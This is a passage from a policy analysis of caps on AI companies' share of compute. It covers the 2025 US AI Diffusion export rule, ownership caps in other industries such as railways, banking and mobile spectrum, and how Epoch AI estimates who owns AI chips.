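When total compute is growing, a fixed ceiling and a share cap soon allow different amounts of compute. Suppose the world starts with 100 units of compute and the total triples every year. That rate is not extreme, because Growiec and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cumulative compute devoted to leading models doubles every six months, or quadruples in a year.

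Algorithms improve too. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. The table applies that rate to all AI and compares a fixed ceiling of 20 units per company with a share cap of 20%. "Equivalent" means the number of units needed in year 0 to get the same result.

| Year | World compute | 20 units as a share of the world total | Year-0 equivalent of 20 units | Units allowed by a 20% share cap | Year-0 equivalent of those units |
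|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20% | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 300 | 6.7% | 50 | 60 | 150 |
| 2 | 900 | 2.2% | 125 | 180 | 1,125 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 313 | 540 | 8,438 |

In three years, the fixed ceiling falls to 1/27 of its original share of the available hardware. Using all the chips would then take at least 135 companies. Meanwhile, a company at the ceiling can do nearly 16 times as much as at the start with the same number of operations. The published ceilings apply to training runs and sites rather than companies, but the same two changes affect them over time.

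Real models show signs of this. Scher and colleagues describe DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as close to the frontier in 2025. That is a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-4 two years earlier. Restrictions may even speed this up. *AI Cap-and-Trade* argues that US limits on chip exports pushed DeepSeek to find more efficient methods.

At the rate in the table, governments would have to lower a ceiling by 60% every year to hold capability steady. Miotti and Wasil's treaty provides for a yearly conference to review the limits, which they expect to fall. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, a much more intrusive policy than counting chips. Faster chips add to the difficulty because a given limit then covers smaller and smaller clusters, and Aguirre accepts that it could eventually cover single chips.

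Delay makes a ceiling harder to maintain for another reason. *The Closing Window* (2026), which analyses a plan based on the one by Scher and colleagues, points out that governments can let people run existing models freely only while none of them is catastrophically dangerous. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, inspectors have to watch every cluster large enough to run it.

A share cap needs no updating as the world's compute grows, but it doesn't limit how much compute a company can have. The company in the table obeys the 20% cap throughout, yet after three years it can do more than 400 times as much as at the start. The cap therefore does little for someone who fears uncontrollable AI, but it does more for someone who mainly fears domination by one company, because others still hold four fifths of the compute.

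Growth also makes a share cap easier to introduce. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Under a 20% cap on ownership, it could sell some of its chips or keep them all and stop buying more. If it stopped buying, its share would fall to 20% once everyone else's compute had grown by a third, which takes about three months if their total triples every year. The government could give a company that long to comply without ordering it to sell anything.

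### How a company could make room for itself

A company at the cap can grow only as fast as the others do. Under a 20% cap, it can add one chip for every four that other companies add, which gives it a reason to help some of them.

Suppose the cap is 20%, the leader has 20 of the world's 100 units of compute, its strongest rival has 15, and many small companies share the remaining 65. The leader wants 30 units, which would be legal if everyone else had 120 instead of 80. It could lend money to 40 banks, universities and regional cloud companies so that each could buy one unit. The total would then be 150, and the leader's 30 units would be exactly 20%. Its strongest rival would still have 15, so the leader would go from having a third more compute than that rival to having twice as much.

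One benefit of this outcome is that 40 more organisations have their own compute. But they are unlikely to check the leader's power if they owe it money and have no plans to build competing models. Lawmakers could count chips that a company finances for others towards its own holding. They could also exclude obsolete chips from the total, because the leader might otherwise pay others to keep old hardware switched on.

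A company can also exceed a share cap because others lose compute. If a company with 10 of the 100 units went bankrupt and its chips were shut off, the leader would be over the limit without having bought anything, and would have to cut its holding from 20 units to 17.5. If there were exactly five holders with 20% each, none of them could add a chip unless the others did so as well. The slowest builder would then have something like the veto proposed for countries that have fallen behind. A cap therefore needs some slack. At 30%, one of the five could grow by about 70% while the others added nothing.

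### Rules that start from the company

A share cap has to define what counts as one company, whereas most laws with compute thresholds start with a model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that safety rules, like a share cap, should start with the company. As an example, they would regulate any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one.

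They mainly object that training compute no longer tracks capability well enough. California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Earlier that month, OpenAI had released a preview of o1, a model that improves its answers by using more compute on each question, along with a smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many leading models at mathematics and programming, but its training compute was almost certainly below the bill's threshold.

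Training compute is also hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed runs, or the compute a developer uses to generate training data. If a model keeps learning after its release, everything it does might count as training. Some dangers, such as an employee stealing an important algorithm, do not come from any one model.

A spending threshold also weakens as AI gets cheaper to develop. $1 billion buys more capability over time, and an efficient developer could build a powerful system for less. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect lawmakers will need to change the threshold less often than a limit in FLOP, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than their models do. That seems right for the next few years, when they estimate the United States will have five to ten such companies. California's 2025 law already combines the two approaches. It defines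 the models it covers by training compute but imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

A spending threshold determines which companies a law covers, but it doesn't limit how far ahead any of them can get. It could make a share cap more practical, because regulators could audit the compute of the few companies above the threshold and estimate everyone else's. That would spare small companies the paperwork, but an error in the estimate would change how much compute the largest companies were allowed to hold.

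## What happened when the United States wrote compute shares into law?

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US government issued an export rule that limited where companies could put their AI chips. Some of the limits capped the percentage of its own chips that a company could put in particular places. They did not restrict how much of the world's compute a company could own, so a company with 1% of all AI chips would have faced the same percentage limits as a company with 90%.

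The rule also had a different purpose from a share cap. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs most US export controls, wrote the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) to keep the most advanced AI from China and other rivals, and to keep the largest clusters of chips in the United States and allied countries. The White House described one aim as "keeping frontier training at home". The rule therefore tests whether lawyers can define a share of compute and require companies to report it, but not whether caps spread power among companies.

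### Three tiers of countries

Exporters already needed a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China and many other countries. The framework extended this requirement to the whole world and then relaxed it for countries the bureau trusted.

The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the European Union. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would meet certain conditions. The bottom tier covered Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran, and the bureau would normally refuse to license exports to them. Every other country was in the middle tier. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), these included Israel, Singapore and some members of NATO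 and the EU.

Companies could not move up a tier by opening a foreign office, because a company's tier also depended on the location of its ultimate parent. The German subsidiary of a Chinese company, for example, counted as Chinese.

### Quotas for countries and buyers

The framework measured compute in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 working on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of about 15,800. The main quotas for the middle tier were as follows.

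| What the quota covered | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer's imports in a calendar year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| All licensed chips in one country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, if the country's government gave the United States security assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One approved local company's chips in one country, by 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

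These quotas did not cap a country's total compute. The small orders in the first row did not count towards the country's quota, so 30 unrelated organisations that each bought 1,700 H100s in a year would together exceed the country's three-year quota. Chips owned by approved companies did not count either, as the bureau explained in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, and a country could have several such companies.

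The quota for an approved local company began at about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 and rose every quarter until 2027. The bureau chose the figures to keep each company's clusters about 12 months behind the size needed to train the most advanced models. Because it wrote the quotas into law as absolute numbers, the gap would have widened if the leading clusters had grown faster than the bureau forecast and narrowed if they had grown more slowly. The bureau planned to review the quotas every year but set none beyond 2027.

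### Shares of a company's own chips

The percentages applied to companies from the top tier that wanted to build data centres in the middle tier. Such a company could apply to become a "Universal Validated End User", which would let it build almost anywhere outside the bottom tier without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, it had to accept these limits:

- It could put at most 25% of its AI compute outside the top tier.
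- It could put at most 7% in any one country outside the top tier.
- If it was American, it could put at most 50% outside the United States.

An American company with one million H100-equivalents, or about 15.8 billion TPP, would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could put up to 250,000 in the middle tier, but no more than 70,000 in any one country there, so it would need at least four countries to use the full allowance. It could then put another 250,000 in allied countries such as France and Japan. A French company of the same size would face the 25% and 7% limits but would not have to keep any chips in France.

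The 70,000 chips in one country would exceed the 50,000 that all ordinary licensed buyers there could have combined. They would also be enough to train a very large model, since at half their peak speed they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 17 days. The percentages alone therefore could not prevent frontier training abroad, and a separate clause barred approved companies from training the most advanced closed models outside the top tier without permission.

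The limits did not discourage a company from growing. If the company in the example bought another million H100s and installed them in the United States, it could have 140,000 in each middle-tier country instead of 70,000. A company already at the 7% limit in Brazil could add one chip there for about every 13 it added elsewhere. A small company with 20,000 H100s could put only 1,400 in Brazil, fewer than the 1,700 that a local buyer could import each year without a licence.

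American companies could also avoid the 50% limit by not applying for the special status. A company that built data centres only in allied countries could use the ordinary exemption for the top tier, which had no such limit. Even so, Gibson Dunn found no precedent in US export regulations for telling companies how much of their compute to keep in particular places.

### Whose chips counted

The Bureau of Industry and Security defined the denominator of each percentage as the total TPP of the advanced chips "owned by the entity and all its subsidiary and parent entities". Amazon could not have made its foreign share look smaller by assigning the foreign chips to a subsidiary, because those chips would still count.

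The definition left some gaps:

- **Sister companies.** The text named parents and subsidiaries but did not mention other subsidiaries of the same parent. Another part of the framework, an exemption for chip manufacturers, did mention them. Regulators might have treated a sister company's chips as belonging to the parent, but a company could have disputed this.
- **Partial ownership.** The conditions for approval did not state how large a stake made one company the subsidiary of another. If two companies each owned half of a data-centre business, its chips might have counted towards both totals or neither.
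- **Rented chips.** These counted towards the owner's total, so the percentages would barely have applied directly to OpenAI, which rented nearly all of its compute.

The rule counted chips by owner, which suited its purpose because the bureau wanted to know where chips were and who was responsible for them. If another company operated the chips, it needed approval too. But a cap meant to prevent a decisive lead would also have to count the chips a company rents.

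Approved companies had to report to the bureau every February 1 and August 1. Each report had to cover every facility of the company, its parents and its subsidiaries, and account for chips they had bought, moved, installed, lost or resold. Approved companies also had to keep records for five years and cooperate with audits. A company that broke the rules could lose its approval in one country or worldwide. The bureau would measure compliance with the 50% limit on the reporting dates, so a company might have been able to exceed it between those dates.

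This is a fairly complete method for calculating the easiest kind of share. A company can use its own inventory to work out what percentage of its chips are in Brazil. To work out its percentage of the world's chips, it would also need to know how many its competitors and foreign governments own.

### Protests and a late reversal

Industry and US partners and allies protested against the framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). An obvious grievance for allies was that the top tier included Germany and Spain but not Poland and Portugal, although all four belong to both the EU and NATO. The bureau justified the distinction by citing how well each government prevented technology from being diverted and whether its companies would use AI in ways that served shared interests.

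Companies that wanted approval had to meet a long list of conditions. Their server rooms could have no windows and needed either round-the-clock patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. The companies also had to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies. Under the framework, the bureau also claimed authority over closed models trained anywhere in the world on chips made with US technology, but the law firm Gibson Dunn doubted that it could enforce such claims abroad.

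On May 13, 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and told officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Companies would have had to start complying 48 hours later. The administration said it was doing so because the requirements were "burdensome", according to the research company Kharon.

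The first reporting date after compliance began would have been August 1, so no company had to report its shares under an enforced rule. Nobody knows whether the reports would have been accurate, whether auditors could have found hidden chips, or whether companies would have moved data centres to meet the limits. The framework shows that a government can write a workable definition of a company's compute and set a timetable for reporting it.

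The rule's failure is weak evidence against share caps. The known objections were mostly about how it treated allies and how burdensome the whole licensing system was, and a cap on a few very large companies could avoid much of both problems. But a new administration stopped the rule with an announcement, before any company or foreign government relied on it, which suggests that such a cap would be politically fragile.

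### What replaced it

The framework remained in the regulations for the next 18 months, and companies had to judge for themselves how much risk to take, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Bureau of Industry and Security sent the White House a replacement rule on February 26, 2026, but withdrew it about two weeks later, as Chemical Facility Security News reported in *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In late August, the bureau's published regulations still contained the 25%, 7% and 50% limits.

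The delay also cast doubt on an older rule. Since 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The framework had moved that requirement to a different section of the regulations, so when the bureau stopped enforcing the framework, exporters asked whether the requirement still applied, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The bureau confirmed on May 31, 2026 that it did (*Crowell & Moring's BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

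Meanwhile, the government made narrower rules for particular countries. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) agreed to consider exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case. One condition was that shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed 50% of shipments of the same chip to US customers. If Nvidia sold 200,000 H200s in the United States, for example, it could ask to sell up to 100,000 to China. This kind of share limits where a product goes, but not how many chips any one buyer may have.

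US policy on the United Arab Emirates had moved far from the framework, which would have put the country in the middle tier. In July 2026 the US government allowed eight American companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, to receive advanced chips there without a licence. The list of approved companies in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* doesn't limit the share of their compute they may put in the country. The list also includes the Emirati company G42, whose permission expires in April 2027 unless the bureau decides otherwise.

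On November 19, 2026, a new rule formally rescinded most of the framework, including its controls on exporting model weights. It restored earlier licence requirements for many countries and extended them to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exemption for qualifying American companies. Morrison Foerster's summary of the changes includes no new limit on how a company divides its compute among countries.

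The new rule, however, counts compute by user. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. Data centres that share work as a single system count together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among them. The bureau had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It changed course to stop companies from renting chips in third countries to get around limits on buying them, as it explained in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

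## What have separation rules and ownership caps done in other industries?

The US government dropped the January 2025 chip rule before anyone could see whether such limits work, but lawmakers have applied separation rules and ownership caps to other industries for more than a century. Their aims were mostly economic, such as fair access and lower prices, and nobody designed these rules to stop a seizure of political power. The precedents are therefore better evidence of whether such rules are workable than of whether they would prevent a decisive lead.

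### Railways and coal

In the early 1900s, several railways that carried anthracite coal out of Pennsylvania also had mines there. Independent mine owners needed the railways to reach customers, and the railways' abuses drove some owners to sell their mines, lease them to a railway or close them.

A railway that sold coal could also hide a freight discount in the coal's price. *Carriers, Courts, and the Commodities Clause* (LeDuc, 1965) describes a contract in which the Chesapeake & Ohio agreed to sell coal for less than the sum of its cost at the mine and the published freight charge. The courts banned the deal in 1906 as an illegal rebate.

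Congress went further that June with the commodities clause of the Hepburn Act, which banned railways from carrying across state lines any goods they had produced or had an interest in. The clause took effect in May 1908 and exempted timber and anything a railway needed for its own operations. The U.S. Supreme Court later described the aim as preventing a railway from being both "public carrier and private shipper".

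The government soon sued the main coal railways, but in May 1909 the Supreme Court read the clause narrowly. A railway could still carry coal from a company in which it owned shares, or its own coal if it sold the coal before loading it. A newspaper report, *Railroads Cannot Haul Coal to Market From Their Own Coal Mines*, called this "a big hole in the law".

The Delaware, Lackawanna & Western Railroad sold its coal at the mine to a separate company with the same shareholders. In 1915 the Supreme Court made the two companies change their contract but, according to LeDuc, did not object to the shared ownership. In 1936 the court also let one parent company, U.S. Steel, own both a railway and the mills that used it. The government brought another test case in 1943 and lost it in 1948.

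Enforcement was also weak. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways, held that enforcing the clause was the Attorney General's job. It also refused to hear complaints from private parties, so an independent mine owner could not start a case there.

Some railways eventually separated. The Pennsylvania Railroad sold its anthracite business in 1917, although it kept stakes in companies that produced other goods it carried. The Lehigh Valley Railroad was already fighting the government before the U.S. Supreme Court decided *United States v. Lehigh Valley Railroad Company* (1911), and a court approved its separation plan only in March 1923, almost 15 years after the clause took effect. We can't tell from these dates whether coal became cheaper or independent mines did better.

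A law separating clouds from AI models would face the same problems of common parents and common shareholders. Ramzanali's draft bill deals with common parents by covering anyone who owns a cloud company. Common shareholders are a harder problem, because if Amazon gave its shareholders separate shares in AWS, the same people would initially own both companies. The draft's ban on shared directors and employees would help, but large shareholders could still want the two companies to favour each other.

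### Banks, telephones and power grids

American law also separates banking from commerce. Under the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, a company that controls a bank generally cannot own a non-financial business such as a retailer. One reason is that a bank that owned a shop might refuse loans to competing shops. The act treats owning 25% of a bank's voting shares as control, the same threshold as in Ramzanali's draft.

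The act first covered only companies with at least two banks, and many businesses avoided it by owning just one until Congress closed that gap in 1970. Congress left in place another exception, for state-chartered lenders called industrial banks. Walmart applied to open one and withdrew its application in 2007 after strong opposition. The separation has lasted so long that there is no good comparison for measuring its effect on prices or entry.

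The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, a narrower rule within finance, separated ordinary banks from companies that issued and traded securities. Regulators relaxed it over the years, and in 1998 the bank Citicorp merged with Travelers, a financial group that included a securities firm. Congress repealed the main restrictions on such combinations the next year. The press has compared Jayapal's AI framework to this act.

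The break-up of AT&T had a clearer result. Until 1984, AT&T owned most US local telephone networks as well as the dominant long-distance service. Its long-distance competitors needed those local networks to reach customers, much as an AI developer needs a cloud provider. To settle an antitrust case, AT&T gave up the local networks, which became seven regional companies. The settlement barred these companies from the long-distance business.

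AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to about 55% in 1994. Separation was not the only cause, because the settlement also made the local companies give every long-distance carrier connections of equal quality. In its *1998 Biennial Regulatory Review Spectrum Aggregation Limits for Wireless Telecommunications Carriers* (1999), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, argued for keeping more than three mobile carriers and cited long distance as a market where such choice had benefited consumers.

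The companies recombined within about 20 years. In 1996 Congress allowed the regional companies to sell long-distance service once they opened their local networks to competitors. One of them, SBC, bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name, and in 2006 it bought BellSouth, another regional company. By then mobile phones and the internet had weakened the old local monopolies, so the reunited company had less power over its competitors than the original AT&T did.

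Lawmakers separated electricity grids from power stations because a grid owner can delay or refuse to connect a competing power station, but they often stopped short of a full split. In the US, Order 888 of 1996 let utilities keep both businesses but required them to offer other generators access to their transmission lines on equal terms. The European Union preferred separate ownership in a 2009 law, but countries could instead let an energy company keep its grid under an independent operator or strict internal barriers.

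Governments that separated electricity grids from power stations usually made other changes at the same time, such as opening retail sales to competition, so the effect of separation on prices is difficult to isolate. Britain split its grid from its power stations when it privatised the industry in 1990. The grid stayed separate, but power stations and retail suppliers combined, and six large companies came to dominate both businesses.

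### The cap on mobile spectrum

The American limit on radio spectrum is the closest to a compute cap of the ownership caps in other industries. Spectrum is the range of frequencies that carries mobile calls and data, and like compute it is a scarce input that every competitor needs. Until the mid-1990s most areas had only two mobile carriers, because the FCC had awarded two licences in each. Before auctioning many more, the FCC worried that a few carriers would acquire enough of them to shut out competitors or leave capacity idle to keep prices high.

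In 1994 the US Federal Communications Commission limited each wireless carrier to 45 megahertz (MHz) of spectrum in any one area. Because the total was also fixed, at about 180 MHz, the limit worked as a 25% share cap and guaranteed room for at least four carriers.

The FCC also had to decide whose spectrum counted:

- Anyone with a stake of 20% or more in a carrier had to count that carrier's spectrum. The threshold was 40% for small businesses and, from 1999, for passive institutional investors.
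- Directors had to count their company's spectrum, and so did an outside manager who set a carrier's prices or services.
- Loans did not count, and options to buy shares counted only once the holder used them.
- Two licence areas overlapped if they had at least 10% of the population of the relevant area in common.

In a compute cap, the same treatment of loans would let a leading AI company make room for itself by financing small chip owners.

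In 1999 the FCC preferred a fixed limit on spectrum holdings to judging each deal separately, partly because companies could plan around a known number. It also said that auctions would take much longer if officials had to study every bidder's effect on competition, that its ordinary review of licence transfers missed purchases of minority stakes, and that antitrust agencies might not have time to examine small deals. A federal appeals court agreed that a spectrum cap might need a clear numerical limit to be effective.

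The court also let the FCC count spectrum regardless of how a carrier used it. BellSouth wanted to exclude frequencies that carried data instead of calls, but a carrier could later switch them to calls. A regulator could use the same reasoning to count all AI chips, since owners can move many of them between inference and training.

### What happened under the cap

New carriers entered and prices fell. By the end of 2000, 75% of Americans lived in a county with at least five mobile carriers, according to the FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review* (2002). Mobile prices fell 12.3% that year, while overall consumer prices rose 3.4%. A Yankee Group study found that the average price per minute in New York dropped 18% after the first new carrier arrived and another 30% after the second. However, consultants for Bell Atlantic, which opposed the cap, found that a third carrier cut prices sharply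 but a fourth and fifth had little further effect.

The cap was only one cause. The FCC had also released a lot of new spectrum and technology was improving, and the carrier AirTouch considered these more important than the cap. Few carriers were near the limit, and the FCC found only four cases of a carrier at the cap in the 50 largest metropolitan areas.

The cap's main effect was probably to prevent mergers. A carrier with 25 MHz and another with 30 MHz in the same city would each have been well below the limit, but they could not have merged because their combined spectrum would have exceeded it.

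Equal access to spectrum did not produce equal market shares. The cap kept the Herfindahl index for spectrum at or below 2,500, but in Chicago the index for customers was 3,360 in January 1999 by one analysis, down from 4,119 a year earlier. It remained high because the two original carriers still had most of the customers. A carrier could also serve more people with the same spectrum by building more towers or using better antennas. Similarly, an AI company at a compute cap could do more with the same compute by using more efficient algorithms.

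### Why the FCC dropped it

Congress had told the FCC in 1996 to review its telecommunications rules every two years and repeal any that competition had made unnecessary, so the growth of competition under the cap became a reason for abolishing it. In November 2001, the FCC concluded that the cap could block mergers that were good for the public, and that officials should judge each deal on its facts. The Bush administration had wanted immediate repeal, and its telecommunications agency, the NTIA, argued that the cap discouraged carriers from offering new data services.

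The FCC voted 3–1 to loosen its spectrum cap (Nobel, 2001, *FCC Loosens Spectrum Cap*). The limit rose immediately to 55 MHz, enough for the two imaginary carriers with 25 and 30 MHz to merge. The cap ended on January 1, 2003 (FCC, 2001).

The industry then consolidated. Six national carriers had 79% of subscribers at the end of 2003, and ten years later four had 97%, according to the FCC's *Policies Regarding Mobile Spectrum Holdings* (2014). T-Mobile's purchase of Sprint in 2020 reduced the four to three. The cap might not have prevented all of this, because the FCC would probably have raised it as more spectrum came into use. But carriers did recombine without the cap, as the FCC had warned in 1999 that they might.

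Since 2004 the FCC has used a screen to decide which wireless deals need closer study. One part measures market concentration, measured by customers. The other checks whether a carrier would hold about a third or more of the spectrum suitable and available for mobile service in an area. The FCC can still approve a deal that reaches that threshold.

The FCC decides which frequencies count as suitable, so it can change carriers' shares even when none of them buys or sells a licence. In 2014 it added several bands to the total and removed others. Leaving aside spectrum it had yet to auction, its figures imply that the total rose from about 452 to 580.5 MHz. The one-third trigger would have risen from about 151 to 194 MHz, so a carrier with 170 MHz would have been above the trigger before the change and below it afterwards.

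Carriers complained about both the changes and the method. AT&T said "we don't know how much spectrum we're allowed to hold", according to the FCC's *Policies Regarding Mobile Spectrum Holdings* (2012). Verizon wanted the FCC to count more bands in the total, which would have reduced Verizon's share. Sprint objected that the screen treated all frequencies as equally valuable, although lower frequencies travel farther and pass through walls better.

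Sprint's argument had merit, since by 2014 Verizon and AT&T together held more than 90% of the spectrum in the original cellular band and about 72% of another important low band. To prevent excessive concentration, the FCC gave extra weight to low frequencies in its reviews and reserved up to 30 MHz in an upcoming auction. A regulator counting chips would similarly have to decide whether to give some chips more weight, because a single total can hide one company's control of the most useful hardware.

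### Limits on buying and limits on growing

The national limit on bank deposits is easier to calculate. The Riegle-Neal Act of 1994 barred a bank from buying one in another state if the combined company would hold more than 10% of all deposits in insured American institutions. Regulators calculate the share from reports that the institutions already have to file. The limit did not cover purchases of savings institutions until Congress extended it in 2010.

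But a bank may exceed 10% by attracting more customers. JPMorgan Chase did, and it could still buy First Republic in 2023 because the law exempts purchases of failing banks. The exemption is reasonable in a crisis, when only a very large bank may be able to rescue another, but it also lets the largest bank grow while its competitors are collapsing. In 2010 Congress added a second limit, which blocks mergers that would give one company more than 10% of the liabilities of large financial companies. It also allows internal growth.

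The US caps the share of television households that one company's stations can reach. The FCC calculates this share by adding up the households in every area where the company owns a station, whether or not they watch it, and dividing by all households with a television. Congress set the cap at 39% in 2004, after the FCC had tried to raise it from 35% to 45%. The 39% cap was just high enough that the largest owners didn't have to sell stations.

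An old exception made the television limit much looser than it looked. From 1985 the FCC counted only half the households in a station's area if the station broadcast on ultra-high frequencies (UHF), whose signals were then weaker. An owner with only UHF stations could therefore reach 78% of households under a 39% limit. Digital broadcasting removed the technical reason for the exception, and the FCC abolished it in 2016 but restored it the next year under new leadership.

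| Rule | Share of what | Limit on acquisitions | Limit on internal growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum cap, 1994–2003 | Mobile spectrum in one area | Yes, including licences won at auction | None on customers or traffic |
| Spectrum screen, from 2004 | Spectrum that the FCC considers suitable and available | Closer review above about one third | None on customers or traffic |
| Bank deposit limit, from 1994 | Deposits in insured US institutions | Yes, except for failing banks | None |
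| Television limit, as set in 2004 | US households within the areas of a company's stations | Yes, with the UHF discount | None on ratings, and no forced sales because of population growth |

A compute cap modelled on the deposit limit would restrict only mergers, so it would miss most growth in compute. AI companies and their cloud suppliers gain compute mainly by installing new chips. Google could double its fleet of chips without buying another company.

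The spectrum cap came closer to controlling growth, but only because carriers cannot make more spectrum and had to get every additional megahertz from the government or another licence holder. None of these caps stopped a company from producing more of whatever the regulator counted. Some arms-control treaties have limited production in this way, but they applied to states rather than companies.

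### From licences to chips

The FCC knew who held each frequency because it had issued the licence. Bank regulators know every insured bank and receive its financial reports. No American agency licenses everyone who owns AI chips, and a domestic buyer generally needs no permission to install them. To copy the spectrum cap, a government would first have to create a register of large chip owners and make them report changes in their holdings.

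It would probably also have to approve large purchases in advance, since refusing a company permission to buy chips is easier than forcing it to switch off or sell working ones. The FCC's experience suggests that approvals can be fairly quick when the limit is a simple number. In the year to August 2001, the FCC handled transfers of about 1,305 licences covered by its cap, most of them within 90 days. But the total amount of spectrum barely changed during a review, while the world's compute is growing so fast that an AI company's calculated share could be out of date by the time officials approved its purchase.

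## Can an actor's share of frontier compute be measured?

Outsiders can estimate fairly well who owns the world's AI chips, but their estimates of who uses them are less reliable. Neither estimate is precise enough to justify penalising a company that is close to a cap. There is no register of AI chips to consult, so Epoch AI, the main public source, bases its estimates on company accounts, analysts' reports and the power capacity of data centres.

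Better data would solve only part of the problem, because "share of compute" has several reasonable meanings. A company can exceed a 25% cap under one meaning and be far below it under another.

### What lawmakers would have to define

Whether a cap counts compute by owner or by user matters most for OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their compute. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). By the end of June it had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, almost all of which a cap on ownership would miss.

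Even ownership can be unclear. Epoch AI assigns chips to the company that controls them rather than applying a strict legal test, because outside investors sometimes own part of a data centre through a joint venture. Such arrangements may become more common. The chip company Broadcom is working with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to provide more than 20 gigawatts of computing infrastructure for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028 (CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*). If an investment fund held legal title to those chips, a cap based on title would count them toward the fund's share.

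Lawmakers could count every chip a company owns or rents toward its share. SpaceX, for example, owns Colossus 1, a data centre near Memphis with about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and agreed in May 2026 to rent all of it to Anthropic. Both companies would have to count those chips. Counting chips twice would make any percentage cap stricter than it looks.

The total also needs a definition. The broadest total includes every AI chip in the world, even those used to choose advertisements or model proteins. A narrower total would include only the compute that leading developers use for their most advanced models, but nobody has drawn that boundary clearly. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) has no general rule for whether a system such as a video generator counts as frontier AI.

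Chips also take time to install. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of them were running by then if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. A company running 2 million would have 10% of the chips sold, but between 12.5% and 17% of those in operation.

A cap could instead limit the operations that chips perform. Epoch AI counts the chips available to a developer, whether or not they are in use, so it doesn't estimate the operations they perform. Available capacity seems the better measure for preventing a decisive lead, because a company could stay under a limit on operations by keeping a large reserve of chips idle, then switch the reserve on when it mattered most.

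Finally, regulators need a way to add up the computing power of different chips. Converting them to H100-equivalents by peak speed ignores differences in memory and software. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where raw speed is usually the bottleneck.

A company's measured share of inference capacity can depend heavily on the metric used. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as computing capacity. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that, by this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A company that started that year with 25% of the world's capacity, in chips of average quality, and bought no more would end it with 9.6% of the 8-bit capacity but only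 5.4% of the inference capacity.

### How Epoch AI estimates ownership

The estimates start with sales. Nvidia publishes its revenue but does not consistently break it down by chip. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, its revenue from computing products for data centres was $102.3 billion. Epoch AI divides that revenue among the chips using the company's remarks to investors, then uses estimated prices to calculate how many of each Nvidia sold.

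In most of the resulting ranges, the high estimate is about twice the low one, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. The figures are most reliable for Nvidia, partly because Epoch AI can check them against some totals the company has disclosed, and least reliable for Amazon's Trainium chips. The database doesn't subtract retired chips, but sales have grown so fast that old chips make up little of the total.

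The next step is to work out who bought the chips. Nvidia has told investors that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI divides that half among them using figures from Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia. It estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024, Meta for 11%, and Amazon and Google for 8% each.

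Epoch AI had few new analysts' figures for 2025, so it adjusted the old ones. It raised Meta's share to about 13% because a constant share would have meant that Meta was spending a smaller part of its investment budget on Nvidia chips, which is unlikely during an AI boom. It put Oracle at 7% to 8%, mainly because Oracle was investing about half as much as Meta and spending most of it on equipment. These inferences are sensible, but a company facing a fine could easily dispute them.

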